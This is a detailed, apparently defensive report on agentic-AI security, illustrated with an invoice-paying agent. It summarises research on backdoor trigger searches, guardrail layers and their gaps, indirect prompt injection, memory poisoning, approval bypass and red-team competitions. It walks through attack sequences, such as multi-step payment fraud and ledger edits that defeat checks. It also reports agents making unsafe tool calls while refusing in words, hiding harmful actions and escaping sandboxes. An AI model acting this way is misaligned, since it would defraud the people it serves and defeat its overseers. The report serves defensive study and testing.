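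The most successful method tested was also the simplest. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour followed. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17, or 61%. Three more sophisticated methods, which use the model's gradients to construct a trigger, never recovered the planted one.

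Even the 50% and 61% are generous as detection rates, because the researchers used information a real defender wouldn't have. They added the real trigger to the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The search also covers only single tokens. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million model runs, and testing every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion.

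Hughes and colleagues give no overall false-alarm rate, and it depends heavily on the model. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens produced the wrong label, so nearly every candidate looked like a trigger. In another, the typical random token led the model to give harmful answers on 53% of prompts. With so many false candidates, the real trigger was sometimes hard to identify, ranking as low as 345th. The researchers argue that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. That is a reason not to use the model, but it doesn't prove that anyone poisoned it.

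Hughes and colleagues used measurements from inside the model to filter out false candidates. For each candidate, they measured how strongly small changes to the input altered the way the behaviour depended on the weights, then divided the result by the same measurement without the candidate. Real triggers tended to lower this ratio more than other successful tokens did. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false ones and almost none of the real ones.

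They also noticed that some backdoored models scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower than clean versions on a test of truthfulness, but their own defender has no clean version to compare against. The most difficult backdoor had no trigger word, and the model turned negative whenever the conversation was about a particular person. Some triggers were easier to find than their makers intended. For example, a backdoor tied to one American politician also responded to the names of two others, so a searcher could find it without guessing the exact phrase.

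When the company checks its own fine-tuning, it has the advantage of being able to compare the model before and after. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) do this in *Localize-and-Detect* without access to the weights. They run both models on 141 kinds of task and pick the three on which their next-token predictions differ most. Then they look for wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's. They tested 216 poisoned models and report few false alarms on clean ones.

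The method is meant for poison that affects a whole kind of task, such as every summary. A backdoor with a rare trigger would not show up in ordinary answers. A backdoor already in the downloaded model would be present in both versions, so the comparison could miss it. Sun and colleagues search for repeated text, so the invoice company would have to adapt the method to look for repeated account numbers or tool calls.

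#### Watching the agent's actions

Hu and colleagues consider the most practical defence to be software outside the model that checks each action before it runs, since nobody can guarantee clean training data. This can work whatever the trigger was, because the agent still has to attempt the harmful action. The check needs no access to the weights or training data, but it must be able to recognise the action as harmful. An unknown program from the internet stands out among an agent's usual commands, but a fraudulent payment looks much like a genuine one, so the invoice company must instead limit what the agent may do.

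### Reading a sample of the traces

The company can screen its fine-tuning data without special software by having someone read a random sample. If k of the 5,000 traces are poisoned and the reviewer reads n of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned trace is about 1 − (1 − k/5,000)^n. With 100 poisoned traces and a sample of 150, the chance is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. With 10 poisoned traces and the same sample size, it is only about 26%.

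Including a poisoned trace is not the same as recognising it. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer recognises one poisoned trace in five, because the trigger is an ordinary phrase and the payment looks normal:

| Poisoned traces among the 5,000 | Chance that 150 random traces include one | Chance that the reviewer recognises one | Traces to read for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
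| 100 | 95% | 45% | About 150 |
| 50 | 78% | 26% | About 290 |
| 10 | 26% | 6% | About 1,300 |

The fine-tuning experiments help in choosing a row. The curve that Souly and colleagues fitted implies that 10 poisoned examples among 5,000 would give an attack success rate of about 13%, while 50 would give about 86%. The curve describes harmful answers from one model, so it is only a rough guide to payments, but it suggests that the company should plan for 50 poisoned traces and read roughly 290 traces, which would take one person 24 hours. A 13% success rate might still be enough for an attacker who needed only one large payment.

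Doubling the sample barely helps a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for. If software compares all 5,000 traces with the original records, the company can catch the contractor's edits without sampling. The reviewer's time is then better spent looking for what the comparison would miss, such as an odd phrase that appears in several suppliers' old emails and always comes before an unusual payment.

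### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose the company runs its agent on 2,000 ordinary invoices and every payment is correct. That is good evidence that the agent can do its job and rarely misdirects payments when no trigger is present, but it is almost no evidence about backdoors, because a poisoned agent would also pay these invoices correctly.

A trigger search that finds nothing is some evidence that a model has no backdoor. If 20 of 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor (an invented figure), a search that finds half of all backdoors and never raises a false alarm would catch 10 of them. Of the 990 models that pass, 10 would still have a backdoor, so a clean result lowers the risk from 2% to about 1%. The ToxScreen search found roughly half when the real trigger was on the list. If the trigger is a phrase or a topic that the search doesn't cover, the risk stays at 2%.

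The result also applies only to the model the company tested. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a backdoor that hardly worked after pretraining became reliable after clean fine-tuning, so the company should repeat the search on its own fine-tuned version. The register entry for T2 should give the hash of the tested weights, the behaviour the team looked for and the kinds of trigger it tried (for example, "24,000 single tokens, no phrases"), because "no backdoor" would claim too much.

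## Mapping the guardrails and how each can fail

A company that can't rule out a backdoor in its model has to rely on guardrails to block harmful actions by the model. The same guardrails also have to protect against forged invoices, false notes and altered tool descriptions. The analyst therefore needs to know what each guardrail checks and which attacks never reach it.

### The layers in order

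There are about seven kinds of guardrail, and few agents have all of them. An input classifier usually checks outside text before it reaches the model. Training adds two more guardrails within the model itself. The first is instruction priority, which means giving the developer's instructions more weight than the user's, and the user's more weight than text from an email or web page. The second is trained refusal, which means declining harmful requests.

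The model's output may go through a classifier and then, if it is a tool call, a policy check. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network connections the agent can reach. Finally, a person may have to approve the action. The order varies between systems.

| Layer | What it checks | What it decides | Probabilistic or fixed by rule | How it usually fails | Sign that it has failed |
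|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Incoming text, often one message at a time | Pass or block | Probabilistic | The text looks harmless, or arrives by a path that nobody connected to the classifier | The agent changes course just after reading outside text |
| Instruction priority | Everything in the context | Which instruction to follow | Probabilistic | The model treats outside text as an order | The agent takes a step that no employee asked for but an email did |
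| Trained refusal | Everything in the context | Comply or decline | Probabilistic | A harmful request resembles an ordinary one, or a backdoor switches the refusal off | The agent does something it refused to do in testing |
| Output classifier | The agent's text, sometimes its tool calls | Release or block | Usually probabilistic | Harmless text accompanies a harmful tool call | The agent declines a task in words, but the logs show that it did it |
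| Policy check on tool calls | The tool, amount, account and similar details | Allow, block or refer to a person | Fixed | No rule covers the case, or the rule relies on false data | A ledger edit comes shortly before a payment, or several payments fall just below a limit |
| Sandbox | Attempts to reach files, programs and networks | Permit or deny | Fixed | The agent misuses something it is allowed to reach, or finds a way out | A connection goes to an unknown server, though misuse of a permitted tool may leave no such sign |
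| Human approval | A summary, perhaps with the original documents | Approve or reject | A person's judgement, which varies | The summary misleads, or the approver is in a hurry | Approvals take seconds, or the summary doesn't match the invoice |

An engineer can read a fixed rule and work out exactly what it allows, but nobody can say in advance which rewordings will get past a classifier, because it learned its boundary from examples. This is true even if the classifier gives the same text the same score every time.

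Fixed rules can have large gaps. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 rules that check an agent's proposed actions. The rules missed 6% of the dangerous actions in one collection, whose authors had patched the rules while building it. They missed 53% in another collection, which covered subjects the rules didn't target, such as cloud credentials and databases.

The invoice agent in this illustrative example has trained refusals, an input classifier, a policy check and human approval above €5,000. It has no output classifier or sandbox, and the company doesn't know how thoroughly the publisher trained the model to prioritize instructions.

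#### Refusing in words and refusing to act

An agent can sound cautious and still make a harmful tool call. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that four models made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of runs when nothing checked them. Checking only the agents' text lowered this to 8.1%, a difference that chance might explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, with unsafe calls in 2.4% of runs under the text check, because when it refused in words it usually made no call either. For the other three models, the text gave little indication of what the agent would do with its tools. If the invoice company adds an output classifier, the classifier should therefore check the tool calls as well as the emails.

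#### What a sandbox leaves open

According to an SC Media article by a writer at the security company Sophos, most software for running agents includes some kind of sandbox but often leaves it off by default. The article also mentions several cases of agents escaping from sandboxes, sometimes without anyone telling them to. Even a sandbox that works does not prevent abuse of the tools and credentials the agent needs for its job. For the invoice agent, a sandbox could stop a flaw in the PDF plugin from exposing other files on the server, but it would have to let payments through to the bank, including fraudulent ones.

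#### When a guardrail passes the decision to a person

Some guardrails can refer a doubtful action to a person. In Yang's study, one language model that judged proposed actions referred 47 of 560 dangerous ones. Whether those 47 were stopped depends on what the person does next. Switching between counting referrals as stopped and counting them as not stopped reversed five of the study's conclusions. A company that reads "95% caught" in a vendor's report should ask how many of those cases the guardrail only referred to a person.

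### Three routes to a bypass

An attack can come from a hostile user, a third party who writes something the agent reads, or content that someone planted earlier in the agent's memory. The route determines which guardrails could stop it.

A hostile user types the attack directly. An attack meant to make the model break its developer's rules is called a jailbreak. The company knows which login the request came from, and a filter on user messages receives all of it. Many commercial guardrails address this route.

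*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses for customer-facing agents. A language model judge compares each request, and later each reply, with a list of what the agent is for. On a test set of 2,180 messages, a judge with only a general description of the agent approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. With a refined list of permitted requests, the figure fell to 4.7%. With only a list of forbidden requests, it was 49.0%, because the judge could not recognise reasonable requests that were outside the agent's job.

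These results somewhat overstate how well the guardrail works, because the team based the correct answers on the same list of permitted requests that the guardrail enforces. The team also had to trade security for speed. The model it chose approved at least 99% of legitimate requests and took 95 milliseconds, but let through 15% of one set of attacks. A larger model let through 7% but took 150 milliseconds, which was too slow for Uber.

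Pal and colleagues exclude indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning from their tests, and their guardrail does not inspect the agent's intermediate actions. The guardrail could help the invoice company with a clerk who tries to extract contract prices. It would do little about malicious instructions in a supplier's PDF, because the clerk's request, "pay the invoices due this week", is legitimate.

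In the third-party route, the user is honest and may be the victim. The attacker doesn't need a login, only a way to get text in front of the agent, so the company has to scan emails, documents and tool results as well as user messages. A Google study of public web pages, cited by SC Media, found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. According to SC Media, the best-known successful attacks are still research demonstrations.

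Content in memory is the easiest to overlook because it comes from the company's own store. The input classifier may have checked the original email, but the agent later recalls a note it wrote in its own words. If no guardrail scans the note when the agent recalls it, the next chance to stop the attack may be the policy check on the payment.

### Harm spread over several steps

Suppose the invoice company's input classifier reads one message at a time, and these three arrive:

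1. On Monday, a supplier's address announces a merger and says that future invoices will carry a new company name. The agent saves a note.
2. On Wednesday, the same address gives the merged company's bank account. The agent updates the ledger.
3. On Friday, an invoice for €4,800 arrives under the new name. The account matches the ledger, and the agent pays.

Honest suppliers send messages like all three, and none contains an instruction that a classifier could recognise as hostile. The fraud depends on their sequence. The same outsider supplied both the account number and the record the company checked it against, so the policy check compared the attacker's number with itself.

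Showing the filter more of the history helps, but does not solve the problem. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that examines each proposed tool call and its context before the call runs. In its tests, risks that built up over several steps, misjudgements of what a tool does, and misjudgements of what the user had authorised each accounted for 17.5% of the misses. A guard would have to handle all three correctly to stop the €4,800 payment.

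A fixed rule can also cover several steps if it keeps a record. The payment tool's €20,000 daily limit already does this. A rule that held every payment to an account whose details changed in the past month would catch Friday's invoice without interpreting any of the emails.

An agent can also cause harm by skipping a step. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that guard models mainly check whether the agent is doing something forbidden. If the invoice agent skips the comparison with the purchase order and pays an inflated bill to a genuine supplier, it has called only permitted tools. To catch the omission, a guard would have to check the agent's actions against the steps the task requires.

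### Memory and retrieval poisoning

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on poisoned memory, tested an attack on three agents: one that plans a car's movements, one that answers questions from Wikipedia passages, and one that manages health records. Each agent looks up similar past cases or documents before it acts. The attacker adds a few false examples to the store the agent searches, chosen so that the agent retrieves them only when a request contains a trigger phrase. The agent then imitates them.

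Chen and colleagues added 20 poisoned entries to about 23,000 for the driving agent, 4 to 10,000 for the question-answering agent and 2 to about 700 for the health agent. The paper describes this as less than 0.1%, although 2 in 700 is closer to 0.3%. When the trigger was present, everything the agent retrieved was poisoned in about 81% of tests, and the attack achieved its final effect in about 63%. The abstract's success rate of more than 80% corresponds to the retrieval figure, so 63% is the better number for a threat register. Without the trigger, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average.

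#### The filters tested against it

The researchers tried a perplexity filter, which rejects unusually unpredictable requests. They also tried rewording each request before the agent used it, to try to destroy the trigger.

Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 55% to 60% of tests on the driving agent and 59% to 73% on the question-answering agent, depending on the model and the retrieval software. With the perplexity filter, it succeeded in 47% and 61% of tests, and with rewording, in 50% and 62%, so neither defence stopped many of the attacks. The perplexity filter had little to detect because the trigger read like ordinary text.

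Rewording did much better on the health agent, where attacks succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 54–69% without a defence. Truong-Le and colleagues rate both defences as limited, which is fair for the other two agents but a little harsh for rewording on the health agent. A company could reasonably test rewording on its own agent, but shouldn't assume it will work.

The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier and gave the attacker some access to the store. The trigger also has to appear in a later request. The invoice agent makes this easier, because a supplier can influence a note through one email and include the trigger in the next invoice.

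#### A newer test with a weaker attacker

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice agent. An email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the false preference might leak every invoice from then on.

Their attacker has no direct access to the memory store. The researchers added one hostile passage to one tool result near the start of a series of tasks, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. They repeated this with five memory systems, all with the same recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

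| Memory system | Runs in which the agent stored the poison | Later tasks in which it was recalled | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Runs with at least one later harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

When the researchers tuned the hostile passage to each memory system, the rates in the last column rose to between 30% and 71%. A fuller memory gave some protection. In a test with more varied tasks and about 50 ordinary conversations already stored, the tuned passage led to no later harmful actions with Letta, but it still led to them in 45% of runs with Memora.

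The columns also show where a guardrail could act: when the agent writes to memory, when it recalls an entry, and when it calls a tool. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested no defences, so the table doesn't show which works best. One advantage of filtering when the agent writes to memory is that the source of the text is still known. SC Media recommends treating every write to memory as a security event and logging it.

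The poison also spread to entries created or altered after the original attack, and the agent retrieved such an entry in 18–40% of the later tasks where the poison came up. Even if the invoice company found and deleted a false note, the agent might already have repeated the claim in notes on other suppliers.

### Whether current guardrails do better

A test with a fixed list of attacks can make a guardrail look stronger than it is, because real attackers change their approach when one attempt fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences and found all of them vulnerable.

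*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with a program that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model, revising its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret under their default safety settings. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

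That result is encouraging, but the task suits a fixed check because the defender knows exactly what must not get out. The invoice company could use similar code to block any email containing another supplier's account number, but it could not write a rule for every misleading sentence an agent might put in a payment summary.

*OSGuard* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where finishing the job could break a safety constraint. Without a guardrail, the agents completed 37.8% of tasks unsafely. The strongest guardrail reduced that share only modestly and did not increase the share completed safely.

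Truong-Le and colleagues counted more broadly, finding 660 pairings of a specific attack with a specific safeguard across 98 sources. Researchers had tested only 278 of them. Protection was strong in 32 of those, partial in 107 and limited in 139. The ratings involve judgement, and the two coders agreed only 41% of the time on which part of a system a safeguard protects before they reconciled their work. Even so, a vendor's claim that a product "addresses" memory poisoning may well refer to a pairing nobody has tested.

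Current guardrails can do well against the attacks their designers anticipated. There is much less evidence that they withstand adaptive attackers, except for fixed checks on outputs the defender can define precisely.

### What an imperfect filter is worth

Despite these results, a filter that stops most attempts is useful because it slows attackers down and each blocked attempt can alert the company.

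Suppose the input classifier stops an illustrative 95% of hostile invoices, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who can send 100 invoices has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one through. If the company cuts off the sender after three blocked invoices, the chance falls to 14% (1 − 0.95³). The classifier's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from someone acting on the alerts.

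This only works if the attacker has to practise on the company's own system. Someone with a copy of the classifier could test a thousand versions in private and send only one that passes. A criminal with access to several suppliers' mailboxes could also start again from another address.

False alarms also weaken the reply. Pal and colleagues' guardrail wrongly blocked about 3.7% of legitimate messages. At that rate, 400 genuine emails a week would produce about 15 false alarms, and a busy finance team might stop reading the alarms.

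### How much extra layers add

The usual answer to an imperfect filter is to add another. Suppose three guardrails miss 10%, 20% and 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Suppose three guardrails miss 10%, 20% and 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, then out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first guardrail, 20 of those get past the second, and one gets past all three. But the guardrails may miss the same attacks. The most accurate one misses 50 of the 1,000, and if the other two also miss those 50, then 5% get through, and the company is no better protected than it would be with the most accurate guardrail alone.

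For two layers that check the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for the share that both miss:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are unrelated. For the guardrails that miss 10% and 20%, a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.056. The pair would miss 5.6% of attacks, almost three times the 2% expected if the misses were unrelated, but still fewer than the 10% that the better one misses alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed say more generally that correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer without removing it.

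#### Measured overlap

Yang's study of the 174 rules measured how often real guardrails for tool calls miss the same actions:

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules and a language-model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge missed mostly different actions, so multiplying their miss rates gave nearly the rate at which both missed the same action. The two judges missed many of the same actions, perhaps because some actions are hard for any language model to judge.

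How well a guardrail scored alone was also a poor guide to what it added to the others. An extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting cases referred to a person as misses), but it caught nothing that three judges together had let through. A buyer should ask what a new guardrail catches that the existing ones miss.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly argues that prompt-injection detectors which work in different ways force an attacker to evade several signals at once, which is harder than evading a stronger version of one signal.

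#### When the attacker looks for the overlap

Yang's dangerous actions came from fixed collections, and nobody adapted them to the guardrails. Attackers, however, look for attacks that every guardrail misses. If they find an invoice format that reliably gets past all three guardrails, they can send it every week, and the 0.1% average no longer describes the company's risk.

The invoice agent makes this search easier because it can edit the ledger that the policy check uses and it writes the summary that the approver reads. An attacker who steers the model can therefore defeat the refusal, the policy check and the approval with one attack. The analyst should list the information each guardrail uses and mark whatever the agent can change.

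### The guardrails against T4 to T7

For the next table, assume that the company's input classifier scans emails and PDFs but not notes, contracts or tool descriptions (all details illustrative):

| | Guardrails with a chance to stop it | How all of them could miss | Sign to look for in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4: instructions hidden in an invoice | Input classifier, trained refusal, policy check, and approval above €5,000 | The classifier passes the PDF, the agent edits the ledger before it pays, and the amount is €5,000 or less | A ledger edit and a payment to the new account in one run |
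| T5: a poisoned supplier note | Input classifier when the email arrives, then trained refusal, policy check and perhaps approval at payment | The email states a false fact and gives no instruction, and the agent later copies the account from its note into the ledger | An account number that the agent took from a note |
| T6: an altered tool description | Trained refusal | The model treats the description as guidance for using the tool and emails contract prices to an outsider | A contract search followed by an email that the clerk's task did not require |
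| T7: approval of a misleading summary | Trained refusal, policy check, then the approver | The ledger already contains the false account, and the summary agrees with it | A summary that differs from the original invoice |

T6 has the weakest protection. The policy check covers only payments, the approver never sees emails, and nothing scans the tool description. The only protection left is a habit the agent learned in training, which nobody designed for this case. Four guardrails apply to T4, but a ledger edit followed by a small payment gets past two of them.

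Until the company removes the agent's permission to edit bank details, it should not count the policy check as an independent layer in T4, T5 or T7. For T7, it should also give the approver the original invoice and an account number from a source the agent cannot edit, because an approver who sees only the summary has nothing to compare it with.

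## Testing whether the listed attacks work

The invoice company has listed eight threats in its register and, for four of them, has described how every guardrail could miss the attack. These are all still predictions. To find out which attacks work, the team has to try them on a copy of the agent and count the results. It should decide what to count before it starts.

### Turning a register row into a test

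A test needs six entries. For T5, the poisoned supplier note, they might be (all details illustrative):

| Part of the test | Entry for T5 |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A copy of the live agent with the same model, prompts, tools and guardrails, 200 ordinary supplier notes and a simulated bank |
| Entry point | An email that the agent reads during an ordinary task, giving a false account number for a known supplier |
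| Forbidden outcome | The simulated bank receives a payment for that supplier to any account except the real one |
| Measure | The share of runs that end in such a payment, and the share that reach each earlier step (note saved, note recalled, ledger edited) |
| Number of runs | 300, made up of 30 differently worded emails with 10 runs each |
| Stopping rule | Finish all 300 whatever the results, and halt early only if something leaves the test environment |

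The team has to restore the starting state before every run. Otherwise the agent may still hold the false note from run 1 when run 2 begins, and the later runs will make the attack look easier than it is.

The stopping rule prevents a team from mistaking a lucky result for a fix. If the attack succeeds in 1% of runs, a set of 300 runs has about a 5% chance of containing no successful attacks. If the team rewords a prompt and starts again after each set in which the attack succeeds, and none of the changes helps, it has about a 22% chance of getting a set with no successful attacks within five tries.

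Dehghantanha proposes several other measures, including how long an attack takes to contain. The invoice company could measure how long its finance team takes to notice a wrong payment and stop the agent, since the payment tool allows another €20,000 each day.

T8, in which the agent exceeds its authority, has no entry point, so the team tests it by giving the agent an overdue €9,000 invoice and a Friday deadline. They then count the runs in which the agent splits the payment.

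T1 to T3 need a different approach because the team doesn't know the trigger, and searches for backdoors are unreliable. The team can assume that the trigger has fired and have a script make the tool calls that a poisoned model would make. The test shows whether the policy check, the daily limit and the approver would stop the payment. One run per case is enough for the policy check and the limit because they are ordinary software.

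### A worked design with 2,310 runs

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) used a similar form on a larger scale in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. The researchers, from NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera, tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, an agent that searches documents and the web, then writes a report.

They wrote 22 scenarios, each with five fields: where the attack enters, where to measure its effect, what the attacker wants, how to score the result, and what the scorer should look for. In one scenario, hostile text in a search result tries to get false figures into a financial report. Each scenario had 21 attacks, and the researchers ran each attack five times because the agent's output varies:

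22 × 21 × 5 = 2,310 runs

They scored every run when the agent first summarised its sources, again when it revised the summary, and again when it produced the final report. That gave 6,930 scores between 0 (no effect) and 1 (complete success).

For attacks from outside sources, the researchers put the hostile text straight into the search results. If they had planted a document and the attack had failed, they could not have told whether the model resisted the text or the search never found it. The drawback is that their scores measure only what happens after the agent retrieves the text, and not how hard it is for an attacker to get the text retrieved.

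When the attack came from the user, the average score barely changed, from 0.42 in the first summary to 0.44 in the final report. When it came from retrieved text, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, as later steps removed some of the attacker's material. (The paper calls these steps reductions of 68% and 65%, but the scores fit only if 68% and then 65% of the risk remained, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 = 0.17.)

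That decline doesn't help the invoice company much, because its agent can't undo a payment the way a research assistant can drop a false claim from its next draft. The company should still measure at several points to catch a false note that the agent has saved but not yet used.

The averages also don't reflect the worst cases. At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. Ghosh and colleagues then added an instruction to the agent's final step to leave out links and text unrelated to the topic. In the scenarios they retested, this cut the average score by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in each scenario. They did not measure whether the instruction made the reports less useful.

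The research assistant follows a fixed sequence of steps and its tools can only search, so the study had no scenario for tool misuse. Most of the invoice company's register covers tool misuse, so the company can reuse the study's design but not its scores.

### What Microsoft's red team exploited most

In its year of attacks on deployed agents, Microsoft's red team bypassed human approval more consistently than it exploited any other failure, and observed this bypass at "very high frequency". The testers sometimes wore approvers down with requests, exploited systems that asked for approval only some of the time, or reached a harmful result through steps that each looked too minor to review. In several engagements, an outside input led to serious harm, such as stolen data, without any human action after someone had started the agent.

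Microsoft rates indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning as "high frequency", and the testers often combined them. Many of the most damaging attacks also depended on learning how the agent worked, which the testers could often do just by asking it.

These ratings come without counts of engagements, attempts or successes, so nobody can convert "very high" into a probability. They also depend on which systems the team examined and which attacks it tried. They are a good reason for the invoice company to test T5 and T7 early, but the company can't tell from them how often either attack would work on its own agent.

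Microsoft warns that testing the model alone will not reveal some of these failures, including approval bypasses that need no click and hostile content that builds up over a session. These failures arise from how the system's parts work together. Someone who sends prompts to the invoice agent's model can find out whether it will write a misleading payment summary, but that test doesn't include a tired approver, an altered ledger, or the earlier emails that made the false account look familiar.

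A test of T7 therefore needs a human approver. The company could mix five false payment requests into the hundred that the approver handles in a month (illustrative numbers) and count how many the approver releases. It would set the bank connection to reject the false requests. It should also spread them over the month, because five suspicious requests in one morning would reveal the test.

### Two public competitions

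A company's own testers can think of only so many attacks. Public competitions draw on many more people by paying for successful attacks. In 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted a large one whose sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor competition limited to indirect prompt injection.

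| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a stated policy | The agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, its reply hid the fact |

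Participants broke every model in both competitions. In the successor, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 2025 competition's rates, 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, are not directly comparable because they are shares of user sessions, which contained several attempts on average. Per attempt, the overall rates in the two competitions are almost the same. This doesn't show whether agents became safer, because the models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed.

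Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, while a real fraudster would know less. However, the rates average over participants of every skill level, and each exploratory try counted as an attempt. An expert with the same information could succeed much more often than 0.5% of the time, so calling the rates an upper bound is too strong. The researchers do warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

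A single participant wrote a family of near-identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, five times the success rate against it in the competition. The 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A company with a small testing budget should therefore start with attacks that have succeeded against the most resistant models.

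All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers added after the competition, was vulnerable to 16% of the rerun attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures for one version may therefore not apply to the next.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose the T5 test ends with no wrong payments in 300 runs. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

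(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If an attack fails in all 300 runs, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the team would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a success. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound when none succeed, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a success. One success in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If the approver rejected all five false requests in the T7 test, the true approval rate could still be as high as 45%, because a test this small gives a very weak bound.

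A 1% success rate may be too high for an agent that anyone can email. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at 1% each has this chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Attempts are often not independent. Suppose one wording in 100 always fools the agent and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and emails it 100 times has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who picks again at random for each of the 100 emails has a 63% chance, and one who already knows a wording that works needs only one email.

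The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how repeating attacks affected their success against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that, across attacks with five different harmful goals, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. With an independent 57% chance of success on every attempt, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough. Some cases must therefore have resisted nearly every attempt.

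CAISI also advises reporting results for each goal separately. One of the five goals was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal a user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. An average of the two would not help much in deciding what to fix. The invoice company would have the same problem if it averaged T4 with T8.

#### Why the bound covers only the attacks tried

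The T5 test used 30 emails, and its 1% bound applies only to sending those same emails repeatedly to that version of the agent. For untried emails, the sample size is closer to 30 than to 300. Even if the 30 were a random sample of everything a fraudster might write, up to 9.5% of such emails could work (1 − 0.05^(1/30)).

The test attacks are not a random sample, since the testers wrote whatever occurred to them, while an attacker will look for the exceptions. No statistical formula can correct for this. The register should therefore give the bound on the attack success rate together with the attacks used, the date and the agent version. An entry could state the result as "No wrong payments in 300 runs with 30 emails written by two testers."

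### How a test can mislead

#### Fixed lists of attacks

Many tests reuse a published list of attacks. When CAISI did this, the strongest listed attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI testers then developed new attacks for the same model and tried them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The model is old, but the result agrees with later work in which adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences.

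A fixed list is still useful for checking that an update has not brought back an old weakness. The team should also set aside time for people to write new attacks whenever the agent changes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions because models are increasingly resistant to known attacks and testers need people to look for new ones.

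#### Judges that make mistakes

When a test has thousands of runs, testers usually have a language model judge many of the results. Ghosh and colleagues compared the scores from their judge, GPT-4.1, with human scores on 99 reports, using a scale of 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge's score matched the human score in 76.8% of cases, was lower in 14.1% and was higher in 9.1%, so the judge probably made the agent look slightly safer than it was.

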